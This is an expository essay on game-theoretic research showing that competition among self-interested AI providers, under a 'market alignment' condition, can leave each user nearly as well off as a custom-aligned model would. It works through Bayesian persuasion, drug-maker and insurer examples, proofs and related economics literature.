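# Can competition between self-interested AI providers serve users who disagree?

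## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the intentions and values of the people they serve. Companies with their own interests build most of the systems that people consult. Suppose, for example, that several drug makers each sponsor an AI model that helps doctors diagnose patients and choose treatments. Each model draws on more data than any doctor could read. Each sponsor wants patients to recover, but also wants doctors to prescribe its products. The doctors disagree about what makes a treatment good. One gives priority to length of life, another to avoiding side effects, and a third worries about cost because her patients pay for their own medicine. No sponsor has the same goals as any of these doctors, and no single recommendation would suit all three.

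*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this case with one doctor to argue that competition among the sponsors could give her what no sponsor would give her alone. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. In both papers, a provider is a company or other body that deploys an AI model and has its own objectives, and a user is a person or organisation that consults a model and then decides what to do. The central claim is that each user ends up about as well off as with a model built for that user alone, if the providers' interests differ from one another in the right way.

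Most research on alignment starts instead from one developer deciding which goals and values to put into one model. The dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. According to *Whose Alignment?* (2026), developers often run it on aggregated preferences, which risks building in a consensus value system. Better methods would help a developer who wants to serve people who disagree, but they don't give a developer a reason to do so. If a drug maker profits from a slanted recommendation, a more precise training technique only lets it slant the recommendation more precisely. Letting users choose among providers changes the providers' incentives, because a doctor who gets poor advice from one model can turn to another, and the sponsor of the first then loses its influence over what she prescribes.

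### What "pluralistic" can mean

Pluralistic alignment is alignment for people with differing values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as aligning models to serve diverse preferences at the same time, in contrast to a "Silicon Valley default". Researchers generally use the term for a single system. For example, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) defines it as a capacity to represent and navigate conflicting value systems "within a single AI framework".

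*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard vocabulary, distinguishing three ways a single model can be pluralistic. A model might be asked, for example, whether a man of eighty with a slow-growing tumour should have surgery or whether his doctor should watch and wait, a question on which competent doctors differ.

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. Its reply would set out surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring, with the case for each, and leave out quack cures. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
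- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. If a doctor asks for the view of a person who ranks comfort above survival, the answer has to follow from that ranking.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of surveyed doctors would monitor the patient, the model recommends monitoring in about 60% of its replies.

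Overton pluralism requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poorly chosen range produces false balance. A model can change its answer on request without representing the requested view well, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) judges steerability by fidelity rather than responsiveness alone. Distributional pluralism needs a reference population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask who that would be for a general-purpose chatbot. The 2026 survey treats the three as complementary objectives that need separate evidence.

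The market results use a standard that concerns the outcomes of users' decisions, while the other three standards concern what a model writes. Each user has a utility function, which assigns a number to every combination of the user's action and the state of the world. A market meets the standard when every user gets about as much utility, by their own function, as they would from a model built for them alone.

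A market can do this and still fail all three older definitions. Suppose one model always names the treatment with the longest expected survival and another always names the gentlest. The doctor who cares about survival consults the first, the doctor who cares about side effects consults the second, and neither could do better with a custom model. Yet neither model lays out the range of reasonable options. If neither changes its answer when a doctor asks for another point of view, neither is steerable. And if nine doctors in ten put survival first, neither model's answers follow that nine-to-one split. Conversely, a model that lists every defensible treatment satisfies the Overton definition, but if it gives no information about which of them this patient's tumour would respond to, both doctors may still not know which to choose.

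I would read the per-user standard as a separate property from the others, neither stronger nor weaker. Its limit is that it does not cover shared decisions. Suppose the two doctors sit on a hospital committee that has to stock one drug, and each gets excellent advice from a model that suits her. They now know more about the drugs but still disagree about what matters, so they need a vote or a bargain, which a good market in advisers does not provide. The many-user paper does not model shared decisions like this one, because each user's utility depends on her own action and the state of the world.

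### Influence and revenue

Providers can want two different things from a user. An influence-seeking provider cares what users do after the conversation, whichever model they consulted. The drug maker is one example, because it profits from every prescription for its product, including those a doctor writes on the advice of a rival's model. Another is a company that trains its chatbot to favour a political candidate, since a vote for the candidate counts the same whichever model the voter consulted. A revenue-seeking provider cares about being chosen and paid. An example is a firm that sells subscriptions to doctors and has no stake in any drug.

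The central theorems concern influence-seeking providers. In Collina and colleagues' many-user model, the utility of provider j is a function u_j(a_1, ..., a_n, y), where a_1 to a_n are the actions of the n users and y is the state of the world. The function does not include prices, subscriptions or market share. In the single-user paper, Collina and colleagues state explicitly that providers the user did not choose still gain or lose from her actions. They contrast this with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI agents argue before a human judge and each aims only to win.

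The difference affects what "competition" means. An influence-seeking provider tries to attract a user because it cannot influence her decision any other way. If a rival's advice already leads her to the prescription it wants, it has no reason to win her back. A subscription business would still have a reason, because it has lost a customer. Most AI companies presumably have both motives, and a proof about influence-seeking providers needs further argument before it applies to subscription businesses.

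### How an informed party can steer a rational one

The theorems build on a branch of economics that studies how someone who controls information can influence a person who reasons correctly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the basic model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The judge must convict or acquit. She gets utility 1 for a just decision and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run (which tests, which witnesses). The judge knows what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

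With no investigation the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely. With an investigation that settles the matter, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate one. His best investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant, and also for 3/7 of the innocent; the other 4/7 of the innocent get the result "innocent". When the judge hears "guilty", she applies Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

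0.3 × 1 / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

She is now indifferent and, by assumption, convicts. The result "guilty" comes up 60% of the time, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows 70% are innocent.

No investigation can raise the probability of conviction above 0.6. The judge convicts only if her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and by Bayes's rule, her beliefs, averaged over all the results she might hear, must equal her initial 0.3. If she convicts with probability p, that average is at least 0.5 × p, so p can be at most 0.6.

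Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 of the 70 who are innocent, so she decides 70 cases correctly. She would also have decided 70 correctly by acquitting everyone. The investigation therefore leaves her no better off than having no information, even though she understood the prosecutor's strategy and made no mistake, while he gets twice as many convictions as he would under full information. If the judge were a doctor and the prosecutor were the sponsor of the only available model, 60% of patients would receive a drug that only 30% need.

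### The game among providers

The papers on AI markets keep this structure and add more senders, multi-round conversations, and users with their own private information. In the many-user version, events happen in the following order.

1. Every provider commits to a conversation rule: a fixed policy that determines how its model answers, given what the provider knows and what the user and the model have said so far. Depending on the version of the game, the provider may offer each user a different rule or must offer everybody the same one.
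2. Each user observes the rules on offer to her, chooses one provider, and plans how to question its model and how to act on the answers.
3. Chance determines the state of the world, such as which treatment would work. Providers and users each see some evidence about it, and the providers' evidence is often what the users lack.
4. Each user holds her conversation, revises her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility for her.
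5. Users and providers receive their utilities.

Step 1 is a commitment, meaning a choice that a player cannot revise later, and the prosecutor's scheme fails without it. If he could report "guilty" whatever he found, he always would, so the judge would learn nothing from the report and would acquit. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption of commitment with cases where law or procedure binds the sender, such as when a clinical trial must be registered before it enrols its first patient. For AI, Collina and colleagues argue that training is expensive, so a company fixes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for some time, while users can experiment and switch.

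That is a fair description of a model's weights, but it fits the instructions and filters around the model less well, because a company can change those far more cheaply. The single-user paper also acknowledges that theories without commitment may become more relevant as AI agents carry more memory from one session to the next. Some persuasion is still possible without commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) studies a sender who runs experiments in private and reveals only the outcomes she likes, and identifies a condition under which her best equilibrium is as good for her as full commitment. That result concerns how much a sender can gain, and does not establish that users of competing models would keep their protection.

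In the theorems, a user's benchmark is the utility she would get from one perfectly aligned provider, whose only aim is to maximise her utility. For the judge, that provider would run the investigation that settles every case, so her benchmark would be 1, compared with the 0.7 she gets from the prosecutor. When providers know different things, the benchmark uses only the information they all share. If every sponsor has the published trial data and one also has a hospital's private records, the records do not count. The user might therefore reach her benchmark and still miss out on something that one provider knows.

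The remaining term is Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no provider gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that two sponsors hold the same data and both reveal all of it. If one began withholding data, the doctor would use the other's model and prescribe exactly as before. Neither sponsor gains by changing alone, so full disclosure is an equilibrium whatever the sponsors want her to prescribe. This offers little reassurance, because the same game may have other equilibria in which users learn much less. The theorems are therefore meant to give a lower bound on each user's utility in every equilibrium. They do not cover providers that have not reached an equilibrium, and Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games of this type.

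## One user and several misaligned providers

A doctor has to choose between two drugs, A and B. Exactly one of them will work for her patient, each is equally likely to be that one, and only the two manufacturers have the evidence to tell which. The doctor gets utility 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for prescribing the wrong one. Each maker values a correct prescription at 0.3 and a prescription for its own drug at 0.7. (These numbers, like those in the insurer and three-drug examples further on, are illustrative and come from no paper.)

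If only the maker of A offers a model, it does best with a model that tells the doctor nothing. She then has no reason to prefer either drug, and if she breaks the tie in favour of A, she prescribes A every time. The maker gets 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85. A model that revealed the right drug would bring it only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The doctor ends up with 0.5, which she could have had by tossing a coin. (If she broke ties in favour of B, the maker could disclose just enough to tip her towards A, at almost no cost to itself.)

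A monopolist's advice can sometimes help the user. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, studied an AI adviser with no competitors whose user has to answer n yes-or-no questions. The user wants as many correct answers as possible, while the adviser wants as many yeses as possible, like a drug maker advising a doctor with n patients. If the answers are independent, the adviser's best policy leaves the user with exactly the score she would get by guessing from the base rates. If they are correlated, she can do better, but the advice closes at most half of the gap between that score and a perfect one. Since guessing already gets her at least half marks, the advice can raise her score by a factor of at most 1.5. In a six-question example that Yachbes and Tardos construct, it raises her score by a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

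Now suppose the maker of B also launches a model. If neither model reveals any information and the doctor keeps prescribing A, the maker of B gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It would get 0.65 by disclosing the right drug, so it does. No output from the other model can undo what the doctor has learned.

The two makers cannot settle on partial disclosure either. Let V be the share of cases in which the doctor prescribes the right drug, which is also her expected utility. She always prescribes exactly one of the two drugs, so the makers' payoffs add up to 0.6V + 0.7. Full disclosure gives each maker 0.65, for a total of 1.3. If V is below 1, the total is below 1.3, so at least one maker is getting less than 0.65 and would gain by disclosing fully. The doctor therefore learns the right drug in every equilibrium, even though both makers care more about sales than about her patients.

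### The market alignment condition

Collina and colleagues generalise the feature of this example that makes it work. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and U_i(a, y) for the utility of provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The market alignment condition holds with error ε if there are weights w_1, ..., w_k, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action and every state,

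|w_1 U_1(a, y) + ... + w_k U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

A weighted sum of the providers' utilities, plus a constant c, matches the user's utility to within ε. For convenience, Collina and colleagues make the weights sum to 1, which puts the combination in the "convex hull" of the providers' utilities, the set of all their weighted averages. Most of their results would hold with a different total. In the drug example, each maker gets a weight of 5/3, c is −7/6, and ε is 0, because the makers' preferences for their own drugs add up to the same 0.7 whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

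The constant is harmless because nothing a provider does can change it. The ban on negative weights matters much more. If a provider wants the exact opposite of what the user wants, its preferences contain, in a sense, all the information about hers, but the ban prevents them from being counted with their sign reversed. With only one provider, the condition requires that provider to want what the user wants. Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

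Why would a real market satisfy this? One reason is the commercial rivalry in the drug example. Each drug has a single manufacturer, so a slant that helps one maker hurts another, and the slants cancel if all the relevant makers take part. The other reason is noise. Perhaps every developer tries to build a model that shares the user's goals and each misses in its own way. Collina and colleagues show that if the k providers' utilities are independent random draws with the user's utility as their mean, then their plain average satisfies the condition with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

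k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / (2ε²)

where |A| is the number of actions and |Y| the number of states. With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 415 providers. That is a worst-case figure, and well-chosen weights can do better than a plain average. Still, the argument relies on the misses being independent, and companies that train similar models on similar data may well miss in the same direction.

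### The proof

The ideal rule is the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would choose. Let b be the user's benchmark and V her expected utility in some equilibrium. The proof that V is at least b − 2ε has five steps.

1. Any provider could offer the ideal rule. The providers all hold the same evidence, so each of them could tell the user whatever a perfectly aligned provider would tell her.
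2. If one provider switched to the ideal rule while the others stayed as they were, the user would get at least b, since she could always ignore the others. What she ended up doing would also be the same whichever provider had switched.
3. In equilibrium no provider gains by switching. Each provider's expected utility after its own switch is therefore no higher than its expected utility now.
4. Multiply each provider's inequality by its weight and add them all up. None of the weights is negative, so the inequality keeps its direction. The weighted sum of the providers' utilities after a switch is therefore no higher than the same weighted sum now.
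5. Replace both weighted sums by the user's own utility, minus the constant. Each replacement introduces an error of at most ε. This gives b − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε, and so V ≥ b − 2ε.

If ε is 0.05, for instance, the user loses at most 0.1 compared with a model built for her alone.

The argument depends on offers that providers could make, even if none of them does. The providers remain self-interested throughout. If the user were far below her benchmark, the providers' weighted total payoff would also be lower than a switch to the ideal rule would make it, so at least one of them could gain by switching.

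The third step depends on the providers seeking influence. Each provider compares what the user does now with what she would do after a switch, regardless of which model she consults. The step also requires each provider to predict how she would respond, and requires her to respond well.

The second step needs the most care. Without it, each provider's inequality would refer to a different set of outcomes, and the inequalities could not be added up. Suppose the ideal rule gives the doctor a good deal of information but leaves some doubt. If the maker of A switches to it, she hears the ideal advice alongside the output of B's model. If the maker of B switches instead, she hears it alongside the output of A's model, and she might prescribe differently. Collina and colleagues' three theorems for a single user differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

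### Three versions of the theorem

In the simplest version, the user holds a private conversation with every model and then acts. The theorem assumes that the ideal rule would let her learn her best action, given everything that she and the providers know. Once she learns it, she will take that action no matter which model told her about it or what the other models add. The assumption holds, for example, if a model's messages can convey all of its provider's evidence. Under this assumption, the user gets within 2ε of what she could achieve if she had all the evidence herself.

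This is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for it to hold approximately. If two treatments look almost equally good to the doctor, a trivial difference in what she hears can change her choice, which hardly matters to her but may matter a great deal to the makers.

A second version avoids these flips by making the user's choices smoother. She uses quantal response, a standard model of imperfect rationality. She takes each action with probability proportional to exp(λm), where m is her estimate of that action's utility. The larger λ is, the more reliably she picks the action that looks best. She loses at most ln|A|/λ in utility by choosing this way, and a small change in her estimates now changes her behaviour only a little. If the ideal rule gives her estimates that are accurate to within η, it makes little difference which provider switches to it, and the guarantee shrinks by at most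 e^(4λη) − 1. A higher λ reduces the loss from imprecise choices but magnifies the effect of errors in her estimates.

The user in this version also honestly reports in each round how good she currently thinks each action is. To show that this gives her accurate estimates, Collina and colleagues assume that her evidence and the providers' evidence are "information substitutes", which roughly means that learning one matters less to somebody who already has the other. Two noisy readings of the same patient's blood pressure are an example. The assumption rules out evidence like the two halves of a code for a safe, where each half is useless alone. Two people who hold one half each could quickly agree that neither has any idea what is in the safe, although together they could open it. If the evidence consists of substitutes, agreement does imply accuracy. Once the user and the model agree to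 within ζ, her estimates are within 10ζ^(1/3) of what all the evidence would support.

The theorem guarantees agreement to within ζ, except with probability ρ, after 3|A|/(ζ²ρ) rounds. With two possible actions and ρ = 0.05, getting the estimation error down to 0.1 takes about 120 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, and real conversations may converge far faster. The theorem shows that exact learning is not essential in principle, but it provides no useful number for a consultation of a dozen messages.

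The third version changes what the user does. After the providers have fixed their rules, she works out the average utility she would get from each model alone, picks the best one, and uses only that model. An employer that signs a contract with one AI company after a trial period behaves much like this. Suppose her equilibrium utility were below b − 2ε. Any provider that switched to the ideal rule would then offer her more than her current model does, so she would choose it. Since she uses no other model, what she does next depends only on the ideal rule, not on which provider offers it. The second step of the proof therefore needs no separate argument. The rest is the same as before and contradicts the supposition, so her equilibrium utility is at least b − 2ε.

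This version needs no assumption about how much the ideal rule conveys. If conversations are too short to transmit all the evidence, her benchmark is lower, but competition still gets her to within 2ε of it. The market alignment condition can also be weaker. It has to hold only for combinations of action and state that arise in equilibrium or under the ideal rule, so it can fail for prescriptions that no doctor would write.

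Of the three, the selection version looks closest to how people and firms buy AI services, and it needs the fewest assumptions. But it relies heavily on the user's evaluation, because she has to rank the models correctly by how well they would serve her, including on questions she hasn't asked yet.

### Why the providers have to respond to one another

Collina and colleagues use another case of a judge and her advisers to show that a user can be unsafe even if she consults several models with different biases.

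A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. This time she hears from a prosecutor and a defence attorney. The prosecutor gets 2 if she convicts a guilty defendant, 1 if she convicts an innocent one, and 0 if she acquits. The defence attorney gets 2 if she acquits an innocent defendant, 1 if she acquits a guilty one, and 0 if she convicts. The judge's utility is the sum of theirs, so the market alignment condition holds with no error.

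Now suppose each of them plans as if the judge would hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without evidence convicts everyone. The attorney reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. A judge who hears "innocent" thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and, by assumption, acquits. Only the attorney's report contains any information, so the judge's expected utility from hearing both is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 5/3. She would get the same by convicting everyone without listening to anyone, and 2 if every verdict were correct.

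The prosecutor abandons the arrangement once he takes the attorney into account. Under it, the judge convicts only half of the guilty, which is worth 2/3 to him. If he revealed the truth in every case, she would convict all of the guilty, which would be worth 4/3 to him. He therefore switches to full disclosure, and the judge gets a payoff of 2.

A user who queries several slanted AI models is not guaranteed protection just because the models differ. If each company designs its model as if she used no other, she may combine the answers perfectly and still learn nothing useful. Her protection depends on each company adjusting its model in response to the answers she gets from its rivals' models.

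### When the condition fails

Competition can also fail when the providers are fully aware of one another. Suppose two insurers, rather than two drug makers, offer models to the doctor. Besides drugs A and B, she can now choose a cheap, safe treatment that does every patient some good. She values the right drug at 1, the safe treatment at 0.6 and the wrong drug at 0. Both insurers want to hold down costs, so they value the right drug at 0.3, the safe treatment at 0.7 and the wrong drug at 0.

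If neither model tells the doctor anything, each drug is worth 0.5 to her on average, so she chooses the safe treatment and gets 0.6. Each insurer gets 0.7, the most it can get, so neither has a reason to change its model. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and it leaves the doctor 0.4 short of her benchmark of 1. Adding more insurers with the same interests would not change this. The market alignment condition fails because every weighted sum of the insurers' utilities ranks the safe treatment above the right drug (or equal to it, if all the weights are zero), while the doctor ranks the right drug first. Even the best-fitting weighted sum differs from her utility by about 0.37 at some outcome. The theorem then guarantees her only about 0.26, which is less than the 0.6 she gets by ignoring the models.

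Adding one provider with different incentives would fix this. Suppose the newcomer earns money only when patients receive the right drug, so it values that outcome at 1 and the other two at 0. It discloses everything, and the doctor gets a payoff of 1. The condition now holds exactly, with a total weight of about 0.86 on the insurers and 0.74 on the newcomer, even though the newcomer is not perfectly aligned, since it values the safe treatment and the wrong drug equally.

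The user can do well even when the condition fails. In the earlier example with the makers of A and B, suppose there is also a drug C whose maker has no model, and each of the three drugs is right for a third of patients. Any weighted sum of the two makers' utilities with positive weights gives extra credit for prescribing A or B instead of C. The smallest possible error is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees the doctor only 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, which is no guarantee.

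The two makers can gain by hiding drug C. If they divide the patients who need it equally between A and B and tell the truth about everyone else, each gets 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55, slightly more than the 0.53 that each gets under full disclosure. But if the doctor picks one model after an evaluation, the maker of B can offer a model that is right slightly more often and directs all its remaining mistakes towards B. The doctor switches to it because it is more accurate, and the maker of B gains because mistaken prescriptions that would have gone to A now go to B. The maker of A can then do the same.

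Some stages of this bidding are shown below. They assume that the model in use errs only in favor of its own maker's drug, and that it errs equally often for patients who need each of the other two.

| Share of patients who get the right drug | Payoff to the maker whose model the doctor uses | Payoff to the other maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
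| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In every row except the last, the maker with the lower payoff can get almost as much as its rival does by offering a slightly more accurate model. An equilibrium is therefore possible only when no mistakes remain, so the doctor learns the right drug in every equilibrium, including when that drug is C.

Market alignment is therefore sufficient but not necessary for competition to help the user. The insurers want the doctor to make the same mistake, so they have no reason to compete. The drug makers want her to make different mistakes, which is enough to make them compete even though both would like her to forget about C. In simulations, Collina and colleagues find that competition reliably helps when market alignment roughly holds and helps only some of the time when it fails.

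### Earlier results on competing informants

Economists studied rival informants for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Much of that work concerns an assumption in the first step of the proof above, that every provider can give the ideal advice.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show what can happen otherwise, also using an example with drug makers. Two companies each sell one drug. For each consumer, each drug is highly effective with probability 0.2, independently of the other. Half of the consumers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company wants to maximize its share of consumers, and can either reveal how effective its own drug is for each consumer or reveal nothing.

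If neither company reveals how effective its drug is, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers now buy. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival to 40%, since most of those who always buy learn that that company's drug won't work well for them and go to the rival. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, and consumers learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, they would have revealed everything, so competition here reduces what consumers know.

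The companies in this example can speak only about their own products. If each could also reveal the effectiveness of its rival's drug, it would want to, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected". An information environment is Blackwell-connected if each informant, whatever the others reveal, can bring about any possible more informative outcome on its own. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to ensure that competition never produces less information than collusion would, whatever the informants want, as long as they don't randomise their choice of what to reveal. In the AI model, the corresponding requirement is that all providers hold the same evidence. A market in which each company's model has good information only about that company's own products would not meet it.

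The number of competitors also matters more when each can disclose information only about itself. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models rivals who try to win a customer by disclosing information about the quality of their own proposals. Each discloses more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals.

Doing no worse than collusion is a modest guarantee, however. The two insurers meet the ability condition, because either could tell the doctor everything, but if they colluded they would choose silence. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium for them, as it is for any two providers with the same evidence, but Gentzkow and Kamenica's results suggest that silence is the one to expect. When two equilibria differ in how informative they are, every informant likes the less informative one at least as much,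 and here both insurers strictly prefer it. When all informants can send the same signals and the environment is Blackwell-connected, adding informants or setting their interests further apart cannot make the least informative equilibria less informative. If their interests are strictly opposed, so that one side's gain is always another's loss, only the most informative outcomes are equilibria. Market alignment is a weaker condition than strict opposition. The makers of A and B both gain when patients recover, so their interests are only partly opposed, and the doctor still learns everything.

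*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In its model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A sophisticated decision maker who knows what each party wants may not need competition, since she can treat a party's silence as a sign that the evidence is bad for that party. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary of a central result of the paper, everything comes out if, in each state of the world, some party wants that state known.

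Market alignment provides a looser version of that last requirement. Whenever the user falls more than 2ε short of her benchmark, some provider would prefer, on average over all cases, that she had the ideal advice. But she can't treat silence as an admission here, because a provider that committed to silence before seeing any evidence would stay silent even if the evidence were good. The doctor who hears nothing from the monopolist's model therefore has no reason to suspect drug A.

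*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) is the closest forerunner of the selection version. A policymaker has to decide whether to adopt a policy that is beneficial with probability 0.5, and she gets 1 for a correct decision. Each of two experts is unbiased with some small probability p and otherwise wants the policy adopted regardless. With only one expert, her expected payoff is 0.5 + p/2. When both experts commit to how they will report and she picks one of them, she decides correctly every time in every equilibrium, however small p is. This is because an expert can copy his rival's offer and make it slightly more informative only in the cases where his interests coincide with hers. The change benefits both him and the policymaker, so she chooses him, and the rival then has to improve on his offer. Gradwohl and colleagues compare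 this process to a war of attrition.

The policymaker can do much worse by listening to both experts. In one equilibrium, biased experts always recommend adoption, and she rejects the policy only if at least one expert advises against it. With p = 0.1, her expected utility is about 0.6, compared with 1 when she listens to only one expert. Together with the selection theorem of Collina and colleagues, this gives users a reason to choose one adviser on its record instead of polling several, at least if they can judge the record.

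At p = 0 the result fails and the policymaker is back to 0.5, because two experts who are certain to share a bias have nothing to compete over. The insurers are in the same position. If each insurer had even a small independent chance, from case to case, of wanting what the doctor wants, and the doctor picked one model, the insurers would have to disclose under the theorem. Gradwohl and colleagues rely on providers being unsure of one another's interests, while Collina and colleagues allow those interests to be common knowledge but require them to differ in a way that balances out. Providers known to share an interest that conflicts with the user's meet neither requirement.

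## Many users, each offered a different model

When a provider serves many users, an offer that wins over one user might lead others to do things the provider dislikes, so the provider may hold back advice it would give if it had only one user. In their many-user paper, Collina and colleagues first study a market without this problem, in which every provider can offer each user a different model. They have in mind chatbots that remember earlier conversations or profile their users in other ways, such as from browser history.

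Suppose two doctors treat the same disease, and each can prescribe a mild treatment or a strong one. (The numbers here and in the wholesalers' example below are illustrative.) On scales of 100 points, the strong treatment lowers every patient's comfort by 40 points and raises survival by 5, 15 or 65 points, depending on the kind of patient. The three kinds are equally common, and only the providers can tell them apart. One doctor gives survival 80% of the weight and comfort 20%, so for her the strong treatment is worth it if it adds more than 10 points of survival. The other weighs the two equally, so for her it must add more than 40. Even if both doctors knew which kind of patient they were treating, they would treat the middle kind differently, and each would be right by her own standards.

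A life insurer and a home-care company offer models. The insurer cares only about how long patients live. The home-care company, which receives a fixed fee per patient, cares only about how comfortable they are. The table shows which patients get the strong treatment, assuming that a doctor who is indifferent does what the provider prefers.

| Who offers a model | Doctor who puts 80% on survival | Doctor who weighs both equally |
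|---|---|---|
| Life insurer only | All patients | Those who gain 15 or 65 points |
| Home-care company only | Those who gain 65 points | None |
| Both companies | Those who gain 15 or 65 points | Those who gain 65 points |

When only one company offers a model, it tells each doctor just enough to sway her toward the choice it prefers. The home-care company tells the survival-minded doctor only whether her patient would gain 65 points. The other patients gain 10 points on average, exactly the gain at which she is indifferent. The life insurer tells the other doctor only whether her patient would gain 5 points, because the rest gain 40 on average. In all four cases, the doctor does no better than she would without any advice. Personalization therefore helps a monopolist. Collina and colleagues cite earlier research on private messages from a single sender that reached the same conclusion.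 When both companies compete, each doctor gets what she would choose with full information.

### The personalized game

In the personalized game, provider j commits to a list of n conversation rules, one for each user. User i sees only the rules the k providers wrote for her. Each user faces the version of the single-user game in which she picks the best model and uses only that one, and she doesn't need to know what the providers offer anybody else. For the providers, the game differs from the single-user one because a provider's utility can depend on the combined actions of all the users.

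The condition that makes competition work here is Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts. Write U_j for the utility of provider j and u_i for the utility of user i, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The first part, separability, requires that each provider's utility is approximately a sum with one term per user:

|U_j(a_1, ..., a_n, y) − (λ_j1 F_j1(a_1, y) + ... + λ_jn F_jn(a_n, y) + c_j)| ≤ ε_P

F_ji describes what provider j wants from user i and depends only on her action and the state. The nonnegative weight λ_ji describes how much the provider cares about her compared with other users.

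The second part requires that each user's utility is approximately a weighted sum of what the providers want from her:

|u_i(a_i, y) − (w_1i F_1i(a_i, y) + ... + w_ki F_ki(a_i, y) + c_i)| ≤ ε_U

As before, no weight may be negative. This is the single-user market alignment condition, applied to the parts of the providers' utilities that concern each user. If w_ji is positive, λ_ji must be positive too, because a provider with no stake in what a user does has no reason to compete for her. Every user needs at least one provider for which both weights are positive.

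In the example, both parts hold exactly. With either doctor, the life insurer wants survival and the home-care company wants comfort. The weights w are 0.8 and 0.2 for one doctor and 0.5 and 0.5 for the other. Any other mixture of the two goals would also satisfy the condition, so these two companies could serve a thousand doctors who each make a different trade-off, even though neither company shares any doctor's priorities. But the condition can fail for a doctor who also cares about something in which no provider has a stake, such as what her patients pay.

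### What counts as shared information

When providers have different evidence, the benchmark uses only the evidence they all share. Collina and colleagues give an example in which the state of the world consists of several independent facts and each provider knows some of them. If one company knows facts 1 and 2 about a patient and another knows facts 2 and 3, they share only fact 2. The doctor's benchmark is then what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only fact 2. The proof involves hypothetically switching each provider in turn to the same ideal rule, so the rule can use only what all of them know.

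Providers can share information in this sense without holding any of the same data. Suppose two companies have each run a trial of the same drug, one with 1,000 patients and the other with 200. The first company could base its advice on a random 200 of its own patients, and that advice would be as informative as the second company's. The benchmark therefore includes the value of a 200-patient trial, but not of the larger trial or of the two combined. This shared information is called a "common garbling", which is a signal that every provider can generate from its own data, adding noise if necessary, with the same statistical relationship to the state.

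The definition compares signals only with the state, not with the user's own evidence. This can matter if her evidence and one provider's data are informative only when combined. She could then learn a great deal from that provider's message but nothing from a rival's message that has the same relationship to the state. The proof needs the ideal rule to be worth the same to her whichever provider offers it, so it has to exclude such cases.

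### Why the single-user argument works for each user separately

Suppose in some equilibrium a doctor's expected utility is well below her benchmark. Any provider could replace its offer to her with the ideal rule without changing its offers to anyone else. She would choose the new offer because it is better than what she has. The other users would not see the change and would act as before.

In equilibrium, no provider can gain from such a switch. Because the providers' utilities are separable, everything in them that concerns other users stays the same and drops out of the comparison. What the provider wants from this doctor, multiplied by its weight λ on her, can therefore rise by at most 2ε_P. From here the proof follows the single-user one, with one extra step: dividing each provider's inequality by its λ before multiplying it by its w. If b_i is her benchmark and V_i her expected utility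 in any equilibrium, the result is

V_i ≥ b_i − 2ε_U − 2ε_P μ_i

where μ_i is the sum of w_ji/λ_ji over all the providers with a positive w_ji.

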